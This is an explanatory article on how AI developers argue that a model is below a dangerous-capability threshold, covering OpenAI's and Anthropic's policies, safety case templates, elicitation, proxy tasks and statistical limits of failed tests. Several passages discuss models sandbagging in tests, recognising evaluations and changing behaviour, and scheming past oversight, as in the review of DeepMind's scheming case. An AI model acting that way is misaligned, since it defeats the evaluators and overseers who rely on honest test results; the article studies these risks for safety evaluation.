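# When a developer says an AI model is below a danger threshold: the safety argument and who reviews it

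## What does it mean to say a model is below a capability threshold?

Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety policies that tie precautions to what a model can do. Under these policies, a developer sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability described in advance. It tests new models against the threshold and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. A developer makes a below-threshold finding when it concludes that a model has not reached the threshold, and it can then release the model with its ordinary protections.

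Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its own that December. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that sixteen companies had promised by 2024 to write one. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic chose this design to concentrate its strictest safeguards on the riskiest models and keep more freedom with the others. This only works if the developer sorts its models correctly.

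### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it introduces a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

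For cybersecurity, the two levels and their duties are as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must then do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, either by automatically carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in real operations | Meet its High standard for security; put safeguards against misuse in place before outside release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour in place for large-scale internal use; contribute to better cyberdefence |
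| Critical | With tools, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, start to finish, from a high-level goal alone | Have sufficient safeguards during development, whatever its release plans; halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

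A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its maintainers do not yet know about. A hardened target is one whose owners have worked to make it hard to break into.

Because these definitions use "or", OpenAI needs to show only one of the two abilities to conclude that a model is at Critical, but must rule out both to conclude that it is below. Words such as "many" and "reasonably" also leave much to judgement. OpenAI accepts this and describes the decision as holistic, drawing on all the available evidence, with test scores as one input.

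OpenAI was still using these levels in late 2026. In May, it called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But in November it applied the same labels to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which it rated Critical, up from High for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

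### How a developer gets from tests to a conclusion

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, safe and measurable stand-ins for the dangerous ones. OpenAI's biological evaluations, for instance, cover the sensitive information a person would need at five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Some developers also use a rule-out test, a task that any model above the threshold should pass, so failing it is evidence that a model is below the threshold.

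How much a poor score means depends in part on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. They can write better prompts, give the model tools, let it try many times or train it further. OpenAI aims to test at the highest-capability settings, using a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). Even then, OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a determined user could. A model could widen that gap by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test. If OpenAI detects sandbagging, it plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

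Coverage is how much of the danger described in a threshold the developer tests. If a threshold is about exploiting unknown flaws, a test of whether a model can exploit known ones covers only part of it, however hard the testers try.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. (Developers use various names for such documents; "capability report" here means any document in which a developer gives its test results and its conclusion about each threshold. It is often part of a system card, the technical document that a company publishes with a new model.) The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for a "deep dive"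 such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation.

### Below, cannot rule out, crossed

If OpenAI concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, it must produce a second document, a Safeguards Report. The report must list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can accept the argument, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient. OpenAI made this kind of argument in *Path to Astra* (2026), when it designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and claimed that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

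A "cannot rule out" finding is weaker because the evidence no longer excludes the threshold but does not show that the model has reached it. The 2025 framework has no separate category for this finding. It lets the advisory group treat the threshold as crossed, treat it as not crossed, or investigate further, though OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross. In practice, the company has treated the finding as a reason to act. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company made this finding for Astra a few weeks before the Critical designation. OpenAI responded by tightening security, pausing internal work that did not meet the new controls, and monitoring all agentic uses of the model, in which it acts by itself over many steps.

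If the automated tests stay under their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and "recommend no further action". OpenAI then does not have to produce a Safeguards Report for that threshold. If OpenAI later fine-tunes or distils a model found to be below a threshold (distilling means training another model to imitate it), the new version will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that it is significantly more capable.

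Each of these conclusions concerns one threshold, and a single model usually receives several. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for two later models. OpenAI placed both at Critical, its most serious rating, for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry. For AI self-improvement, it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High but found GPT-6.2 Sol below that threshold.

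Rating a model High in biology normally implies that it is below Critical. thezvi looked at those results and doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating, but was "not so confident that they don't". Below-threshold findings therefore apply to strong models as well as weak ones, and they mark the upper limit of the safeguards that a developer thinks a strong model needs.

### Two ways to claim that a model is safe

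Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries often have to write a safety case before a major decision. Buhl and colleagues define this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting and use. A system that is safe in one setting may not be safe in another. The developer must start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and show otherwise. An independent reviewer typically checks the argument before decision-makers rely on it. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write or review, and there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

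A developer can argue that an AI model is safe in two broad ways. The first is an inability argument, that the model could not cause the harm even if someone, or the model itself, tried. The second is to concede that the model has the dangerous capability but argue that safeguards contain it, such as refusing harmful requests, monitoring to catch misuse, and giving access only to trusted customers. Buhl and colleagues also mention the claim that the model has the capability but will not use it to cause catastrophe. OpenAI groups that claim with its safeguards against a misaligned model, so it fits within the second kind of argument.

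A developer that has moved on to arguing from safeguards may still rely partly on an inability argument. One of the claims OpenAI would accept as protection against a misaligned model is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. The evidence for that claim would be another set of capability evaluations.

A below-threshold finding is an inability argument, or at least the main part of one. OpenAI more or less described it this way when it introduced the 2025 framework, writing that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked.

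A finding that a model is below the thresholds is not a safety case by itself. Buhl and colleagues allow that "the model crosses none of our thresholds" can be a case's central argument, but they say the developer must also justify the thresholds and explain why a model below them poses no unacceptable risk. In their illustrative sketch, the developer first defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It then allows a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and for some additional training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case built on this sketch would be good enough, even for near-term systems.

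The if-then design has a gap here. If a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it must argue in a separate document that its safeguards suffice. If it finds that the model has not, it is also claiming that the model is safe to release, as far as that danger goes, but the inquiry ends there. If that finding is wrong, the company releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it had promised for such a model, and nobody has a particular reason under the company's procedure to look for the mistake.

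### The asymmetry in an older Anthropic policy

Anthropic sorted its precautions into AI Safety Levels in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025 and has since been replaced. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was the stronger set required at certain capability thresholds.

Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. This meant either a gain on relevant automated tests equivalent to at least four times as much effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for a model below both marks, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment.

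Other duties applied only above the threshold. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model required more than ASL-2 protection, but made no such promise for a released model that stayed at ASL-2. It also had to review and re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year after first approving them. It set no schedule for reviewing the reasoning behind a particular below-threshold finding, although an existing model could be reassessed at the six-month mark.

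Anthropic required much more than a low score to find that a model was below a threshold. For a model that needed the full assessment, staff had to map the likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and forecast how much further training and elicitation might raise the results. The Capability Report then had to make "an affirmative case" that the threshold was sufficiently far away. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on that report, as they did on a Safeguards Report, and before deployment both kinds went to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults. On paper, if Anthropic could not meet these requirements, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In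 OpenAI's framework, by contrast, automated scores below their indicative thresholds can be enough for the advisory group to recommend no further action.

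## What argument does a below-threshold finding rest on?

A developer relies on the same chain of reasoning from test results to safety whether it writes a long affirmative case or only reports low scores. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out that reasoning for cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. The institute's companion post, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, describes this as the argument people already make implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

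The template is for a hypothetical model and contains no real scores. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Most steps also need a side-claim, an assumption that makes the step valid, such as that the list of dangers is complete. The case also includes "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. The side-claims deserve the most attention, because if one is false, a below-threshold finding can be wrong even when every reported score is right.

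### From a possible attack to a test score

The template starts from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave what counts as "unacceptable" to judgement, because they think nobody can yet reliably tie test results to a numerical level of risk. They then divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones that AI might make possible.

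A developer may be unable to test for attacks nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template therefore relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline, so even this inability argument rests partly on safeguards. Those safeguards could fail because harm might come faster than the developer can respond, or because the developer would have strong incentives not to withdraw its product. If the developer has released the model openly, it cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

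For conventional attacks, the developer lists the ways harm could occur, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. This attacker might be a data analyst who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The danger is that the model could raise this person to at least the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

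The developer has to assess at least the easiest attacks on its list. The reasoning is that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are harder for people are generally also harder for an AI model. It also assumes that the developer knows which attacks are easy, although governments keep some methods secret.

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The example uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find text hidden in a target system. One set covers discovery, from locating a known flaw using a short description to finding complex new ones. The other covers exploitation, including attacks on websites and operating systems. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search. If apprentices solved 40 per cent of the discovery tasks, say, a non-expert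 using the model would have to score below that. However, study volunteers may try less hard than real criminals, which would distort the comparison. Testers under commercial pressure could also pick tasks that the model does badly on.

The developer must then choose test settings at least as favourable as those a real attacker could arrange. People can work with the model through a chat window, or testers can give it tools and let it act as an agent. The template includes agents because a non-expert with some technical skill might get better results by building one than by chatting with the model. For an attacker with $1,000, a modest effort to draw out the model's capabilities may be enough. For a nation state, testers would need the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and they still might lack the state's private data on vulnerabilities.

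Researchers disagree about how far testers should go beyond what an attacker would do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say that testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, considers putting in more effort than an attacker would and calls this "likely too conservative", but doesn't settle how much effort is right. The disagreement matters less when the attacker is the data analyst, whom a professional team can probably outdo, than when it is a government.

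Finally, the developer reports the results. For the discovery tasks, it would claim that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline. It would support this with an independent review of the results, a record of its elicitation and transcripts of individual runs. It would also need evidence against sandbagging, mainly from fine-tuning the model on examples of success. It could then conclude that the model does not lift this attacker to a higher level, that the other attacks on the list are no worse, and that the risk from conventional attacks is therefore acceptable.

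Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but acknowledge that a real developer would be only partly confident in each. Small doubts add up quickly. Suppose the argument needs eight premises:

- the list of attacks is complete
- the developer has picked out the easiest ones
- the proxy tasks are valid
- the human baseline is right
- the test settings match the attacker's
- the elicitation was adequate
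- the model did not sandbag
- the scores contain no errors

If a below-threshold finding rests on eight independent premises and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, it should be only about 66 per cent sure that all eight hold. A false premise can remove the reason for believing the model is safe, though it does not show that the model is dangerous.

### Why the proxy task must be necessary for the harm

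Goemans and colleagues ask for proxy tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability, and Google DeepMind uses similar language. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is stricter, requiring that any model that can succeed at the dangerous task can also succeed at the proxy.

If a model fails a proxy test, the developer can conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability only if every model with that capability can pass the test. A correlation between the two is not enough, because it allows exceptions, which could include a dangerous model that fails the test.

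Suppose that most models able to help someone break into a water company can also find flaws in unfamiliar code. One model reads code poorly but can guide a data analyst through exploiting a published flaw that the company has not fixed. It would fail the discovery tasks and still be dangerous, though it might pass the exploitation tasks. If it instead helped the analyst trick an employee into revealing a password, it could fail both sets of tasks and still do harm. The developer would need to list that kind of attack separately and give it its own proxy task.

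Passing a rule-out test leads only to a "cannot rule out" finding, because the skill tested is necessary for causing harm but may not be sufficient. For example, a model might find flaws in exercises but be of little use against a real, well-defended system.

Testers can support the claim that an attack requires the step they test by breaking the attack into steps and showing that there is no way around that one. To do this, they need to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be achievable for human misuse, but they see no clear way to do it for an AI system acting on its own, since the system might find a route that no human would take.

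### Warning scores and buffers

Developers often set a warning level below the level that worries them. Anthropic staff have used "red line" for a dangerous capability defined in the company's policy and "yellow line" for a test score beyond which they could no longer rule that capability out. A model can therefore cross a yellow line without having the dangerous capability.

A yellow line, which serves as a warning, is easy to confuse with the threshold itself. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, it set one yellow line at 50 per cent success on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A task counted as a success if the model completed it at least once in ten attempts. The company's original policy had also used a 50 per cent success rate, on tasks of that general kind, to define the threshold. One critic accused Anthropic of turning a threshold into only a warning,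 then withdrew the charge after its staff explained the terms. A capability report can prevent this confusion by stating what each line means and what the developer will do if a model crosses it.

A warning score allows for mistakes in measuring the current model. Developers also need a margin for progress, because they test only periodically and a later version might reach the threshold before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the usual practice. The developer chooses a buffer, in months or effective compute, and then sets a test result that would indicate the model is still at least that far from the threshold.

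Google DeepMind calls the resulting marks "alert thresholds". If a model stays below one, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the real threshold, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review led by the safety researcher Stephen Barrett. The finding thus covers models that do not exist yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a policy with such thresholds for mentioning a "safety buffer" without explaining what the buffer is or how it determines testing frequency.

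Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a buffer can fail. First, the gap between the warning signs and the danger may be smaller than the developer expected. Suppose a developer tests every six months and sets its warning score eight months short of the threshold, based on the recent pace of progress. If progress then doubles in speed, a model just under the warning score could have a dangerous successor after four months, two months before the next test. More frequent tests would help with this, but not with the second kind of failure, in which the warning signs appear at the same time as the dangerous capability or never appear.

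A developer also has to avoid counting the same margin twice. If it uses some of the gap between a score and the threshold to allow for weak elicitation, less of the gap is left to cover future progress.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. For an existing model, they identify three assumptions: the testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, the proxy tasks are valid, and the elicitation was adequate.

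A finding that also covers future models needs seven more. The developer must have

- anticipated the new threats those models might bring
- chosen valid proxies for the early warning signs
- shown that the warning signs have to come before the danger
- elicited them adequately
- left a large enough gap between them and the danger
- tracked everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power
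- made accurate forecasts from all this

They argue that without such justifications, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. They would also have regulators halt development when the justifications are inadequate. This rule could stop a great deal of work, since they think many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified. But a developer could reject the rule and still publish the list of assumptions. Readers could then challenge a particular assumption without rerunning the tests. The AI Security Institute reports that writing the cyber template had a similar benefit, revealing many specific disagreements.

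A more basic disagreement is whether tests can support an inability argument at all. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out all of its abilities. Taken strictly, this would defeat any claim that a model lacks an ability. They allow a partial exception for misuse, where testers need to consider only what human attackers could draw out. "A data analyst with $1,000 could not get this help from the model" is therefore easier to defend than "the model cannot do this". The cyber template argues for something like the first claim, but a developer worried about a model acting on its own needs the second.

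### A Google DeepMind argument under review

Google DeepMind published an inability argument of that harder kind in 2025. It claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests on proxy tasks indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

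Barrett's team of six reviewed DeepMind's safety case in April 2026, spending about four person-months on it. They praised its openness and clear structure but found the evidence thin. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they conclude that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

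The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. They pointed to two accidents: a faulty software update in 2024 by the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and a coding error in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is the better evidence because it caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone, while Knight Capital's losses fall short of the $1 billion mark that the reviewers had set for severe harm. Both cases show that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, but because they were accidents, they don't show how often a scheming model could exploit this.

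Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) returned to the case that August in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Barrett and Robin Bloomfield had both worked on the April review, so this was not an independent second opinion. The team asked whether an imaginary company, RobotCorp, could reuse Google DeepMind's argument if it wanted a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people.

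Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's argument could not be reused for RobotCorp. Google DeepMind had set its threshold at severe harm, while RobotCorp wanted to prevent even a single death. The argument also assumed Google's internal oversight, because a model needs great stealth only if somebody is watching it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the argument was supposedly about the model's inability to cause severe harm but was really about safeguards, and a customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight with it.

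The team wrote a new case with three parts: the inability argument, which they kept, checks on the agent's code, and physical limits on the robots that software could not override. They also listed 18 objections, 11 of them to the inability argument. They had dealt with one, about treating oversight of AI as equivalent to oversight of humans, by replacing the disputed assumption. The other 17 remained at least partly unresolved. The table lists some of the more serious objections.

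| Unresolved objection | Effect on the inability argument | Effect on the case with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model may recognise a test and change its behaviour | Low scores no longer show a lack of ability | Code checks and physical limits do not rely on those scores |
| The evidence on stealth and on awareness comes from the same method of testing | One flaw in the method could undermine both | The safeguards need separate evidence of their own |
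| Tools, memory and accumulated context may add abilities that the tested model lacked | The results may not apply to the system in use | The checks apply to whatever code that system writes |
| AI may use strategies that no human would | Human-level stealth may be the wrong standard | The case depends less on that comparison |
| AI may act faster than its overseers can respond | Harm may not require stealth | Still serious for oversight, though physical limits may help |
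| The code checks may share a weakness | None | Several checks could fail together |

Many of these objections "would be fatal for an inability argument alone", Barrett and colleagues write, but do less damage to a case that also relies on safeguards. In a simplified calculation, the overall risk is *a* × *b* × *c*, where *a* is the chance that the agent can and does write harmful code, *b* is the chance that the code then gets past the checks, and *c* is the chance that the robot's physical limits then fail to prevent the harm. A developer who relies on an inability argument alone has to show that *a* is tiny, because the developer isn't claiming that *b* or *c* reduces the risk.

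If an objection invalidates the evidence about *a*, a cautious developer must assume that *a* is 1. An inability argument then has no remaining support, but an argument that relies on safeguards can still put the risk at *b* × *c*. RobotCorp's limit for harm through scheming in its product code was 1 in 40,000 over three months. It could meet that limit if *b* and *c* were each 1 in 200. But if code that defeats the checks also tends to defeat the physical limits, *c* might be 1 in 10, and the risk would rise to 1 in 2,000.

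These figures for *b* and *c* are only illustrations. Barrett and colleagues had not yet gathered evidence that RobotCorp's safeguards would work or shown how their limits followed from the argument. They changed the imaginary company's decision from deploying the agent to funding more work on the safeguards. Their exercise supports the structural point that a case with several layers can survive the loss of one. They recommend dropping the inability argument from future versions, and expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models.

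### A shorter argument for a weaker model

Writing and reviewing a full structured argument is a lot of work for a small model that fails beginners' exercises. The April review alone took four person-months for one round of comments, and a developer that releases models often could spend much of its safety staff's time showing that clearly weak models are below the threshold. On this view, the developer should save full structured arguments for models that come near a threshold.

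The AI Security Institute partly supports this. It considers the cyber template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, and says confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach a threshold. More generally, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that assessors match the evidence they require to the claim, the severity of possible errors and whether the consequences are reversible.

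When a model appears to be far below a danger threshold, some premises of the argument can be less exact. If the model scores close to zero, it matters less that the human baseline is slightly off or that better prompts would have gained a few points. But the size of the gap is inferred from the tests, and a model can score zero on a test that has no bearing on the danger. The developer can shorten its discussion of measurement, but it still has to explain why the tests are the right ones.

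A short version of the argument for the data analyst attacking a water company might fit on a page. The developer would state the threshold, explain why this kind of attack is among the easiest ways to cause the harm, and argue that any model able to help the analyst succeed must be able to pass the chosen exercises. The developer would then give the scores next to the apprentice baseline, and list the tools, attempts and fine-tuning that the testers used and any reason to suspect sandbagging. The page would also cover which versions of the model the finding applies to, for how long, and what would reopen it, such as a new technique that sharply raises scores. If the developer planned to release the model openly, the argument would have to allow for years of other people's improvements, because nobody could recall the model afterwards.

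## How much does a failed test prove?

A model that fails a task ten times in a row may still be able to do it. Suppose it has the same chance of success, *p*, on every attempt, and that no attempt affects the next. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To see how high *p* could plausibly be after *n* failures, statisticians find the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. This gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

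The table applies this to four runs of failures. The last column gives the chance that a user succeeds at least once in ten tries if the true success rate equals the bound. The figures are illustrative and come only from the formula.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a user with ten tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
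| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Thirty failures can't rule out that a model would help a persistent user more often than not. To show that the user's chance of getting help is below 10 per cent, testers would need 285 failures in a row on the same task. The bound is a worst case. A model that has failed 30 times may have no chance of success at all, and the test can't show which is true.

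Anthropic reported a result of this kind in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The model had 30 attempts at each of four exercises in breaking into several machines on a network, and it solved none of them. Its true success rate on any one exercise could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Pooling all 120 attempts would lower that bound to 2.5 per cent, but only if the exercises were equally hard, and Anthropic had rated two of them easy and two medium.

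In another test, Anthropic asked the model to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. A trial counted as a success if the program scored at least 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy. Anthropic would take a success rate under 20 per cent as evidence that the model lacked the software engineering skills that concerned Anthropic. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13 per cent, which Anthropic described as below the 20 per cent cutoff but close to it.

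With 4 successes in 30 attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the model's true success rate is about 28 per cent, well above the 20 per cent mark. A model whose true rate was exactly 20 per cent would succeed 4 times or fewer about a quarter of the time. The result supports the finding but does not prove it. Anthropic had other evidence, including an average success rate of 23 per cent on a set of hard programming problems where its mark was 50 per cent.

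### From a failed test to a probability

These bounds describe how a model performs on a test. To judge how likely the model is to be above the capability threshold, a developer also needs to know how likely that was before the test and how often models above the threshold fail the test.

Imagine 1,000 models, each with a 20 per cent chance of being above the threshold, so that 200 are above it and 800 below. Suppose that 95 per cent of the models below the threshold fail the test, which is 760 of the 800. The table shows how strongly a failure then suggests that a model is below the threshold, depending on how many of the 200 dangerous models the test catches. These figures are also illustrative.

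| Share of above-threshold models the test catches | Above-threshold models that fail | Below-threshold models that fail | Chance that a model that fails is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 100 | 760 | 11.6% |
| 20% | 160 | 760 | 17.4% |

A failure on the best of these tests cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 per cent to under 3, but the developer learns almost nothing from a failure on the worst. All three tests would produce the same line in a capability report, that the model failed.

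The starting estimate matters just as much. With the test that catches half of the dangerous models, if the developer had good reason to put the chance of danger at 1 per cent, a failure reduces it to about 0.5 per cent, and a better test is unnecessary. If the developer started at 50 per cent, a failure still leaves 34 per cent. Anthropic was moving towards the case with the higher starting estimate when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It found the model far enough below its biological threshold, but saw "a substantial probability" that its next model might need the stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

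*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts weak elicitation or easy tests as long as the developer is testing thoroughly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. This is sensible for weak models, but the developer has to know when to switch to thorough testing, and it may be using the weak tests to decide.

Anthropic's cyber tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how that could go wrong. The company ran easy and medium exercises, and would have moved on to hard ones if the model had solved medium exercises in at least three categories, including network attacks, within 30 attempts, or if security experts had judged the model a significant advance for unsophisticated attackers. The model did not do well enough on the medium exercises, so Anthropic skipped the hard ones. If poor tools had lowered the medium scores, they would also have prevented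 the hard tests. The experts' judgement was a partial check on this.

Nobody knows what share of dangerous models a given test would catch. To measure it, a developer would need models it already knew to be above the threshold. OpenAI has had one such model for cybersecurity since it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. It could run the tests and tools it used on earlier models on Astra to see whether they would have caught it. But testing one very strong model would reveal little about whether the tests would catch a model just above the threshold.

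### Several tests with the same weakness

Developers usually run more than one test, and evidence from unrelated tests accumulates quickly. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being above the threshold before testing. If it then fails three unrelated tests, each of which catches half of the models above the threshold, that chance falls to 3.5 per cent.

That calculation multiplies the three results together, which is valid only if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. Tests in the same suite often share software, prompts and a limit on attempts. If the software cuts the model off before it can finish, a dangerous model could fail all three tests for that one reason. In the extreme case, where the three tests always give the same result, the second and third failures add no evidence and the chance stays at 11.6 per cent.

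Adding more tests can't remove a flaw that all the tests share. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the set-up is bad enough to make even a dangerous model fail everything. However many tests the developer adds, the chance that the model is above the threshold can't fall below about 7 per cent. The developer would learn more by running one test again with different tools, or by asking another team to run it.

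Refusals are a common flaw that can affect many tests at once. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may fail every hacking test even though it has the skill, and a user who gets around the refusals could then use that skill. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that testing a model only before or only after a company adds safeguards can be misleading about its safety. It reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that they rarely tested both versions.

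Anthropic tested the cyber skills of two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the one it would sell and one without the training to refuse. For the biological tests, it used a version without refusals when one was available.

### How much better results can get

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gave three examples of developers getting much weaker performance from a model than others did, or than they themselves did later. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, called the examples "cherry-picked" because the public information didn't allow a systematic comparison. These can show that large gaps occur, but not how common the gaps are.

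#### Meta's cyber tests

The best documented of the three began with *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta. One part measured whether language models could exploit flaws in randomly generated programs of about 100 lines. Some had a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an input spill out of the memory reserved for it. A model scored 1 for a full solution and less for a partial one.

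Most models scored 0 on the buffer overflow tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from all their exploitation tests that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) repeated the tests at Project Zero, Google's security research team. They thought the original set-up made the tasks unrealistically hard. The model received a whole program and had to reply with a single input in a fixed format, without first writing out any reasoning. Human researchers, by contrast, test a guess, look at what happened and try again.

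Glazunov and Brand built a system called Naptime that let a model work in a similar way. The model could reason at length, browse the code, run short scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the system automatically checked whether a solution worked. The table gives the scores on the buffer overflow tests.

| Model | 1 try, original prompt | 1 try, with tools | 20 tries, original prompt | 20 tries, with tools |
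|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo went from nearly nothing to a perfect score with no change to the model. More tries with the original prompt would not have revealed this. Every success with that prompt was partial, so Glazunov and Brand expected the scores to level off at around 0.50 however many tries they allowed. With tools, the model scored above that on its first try. A long run of failures can put a tight bound on what a model does in one set-up, but that bound can be badly wrong for another.

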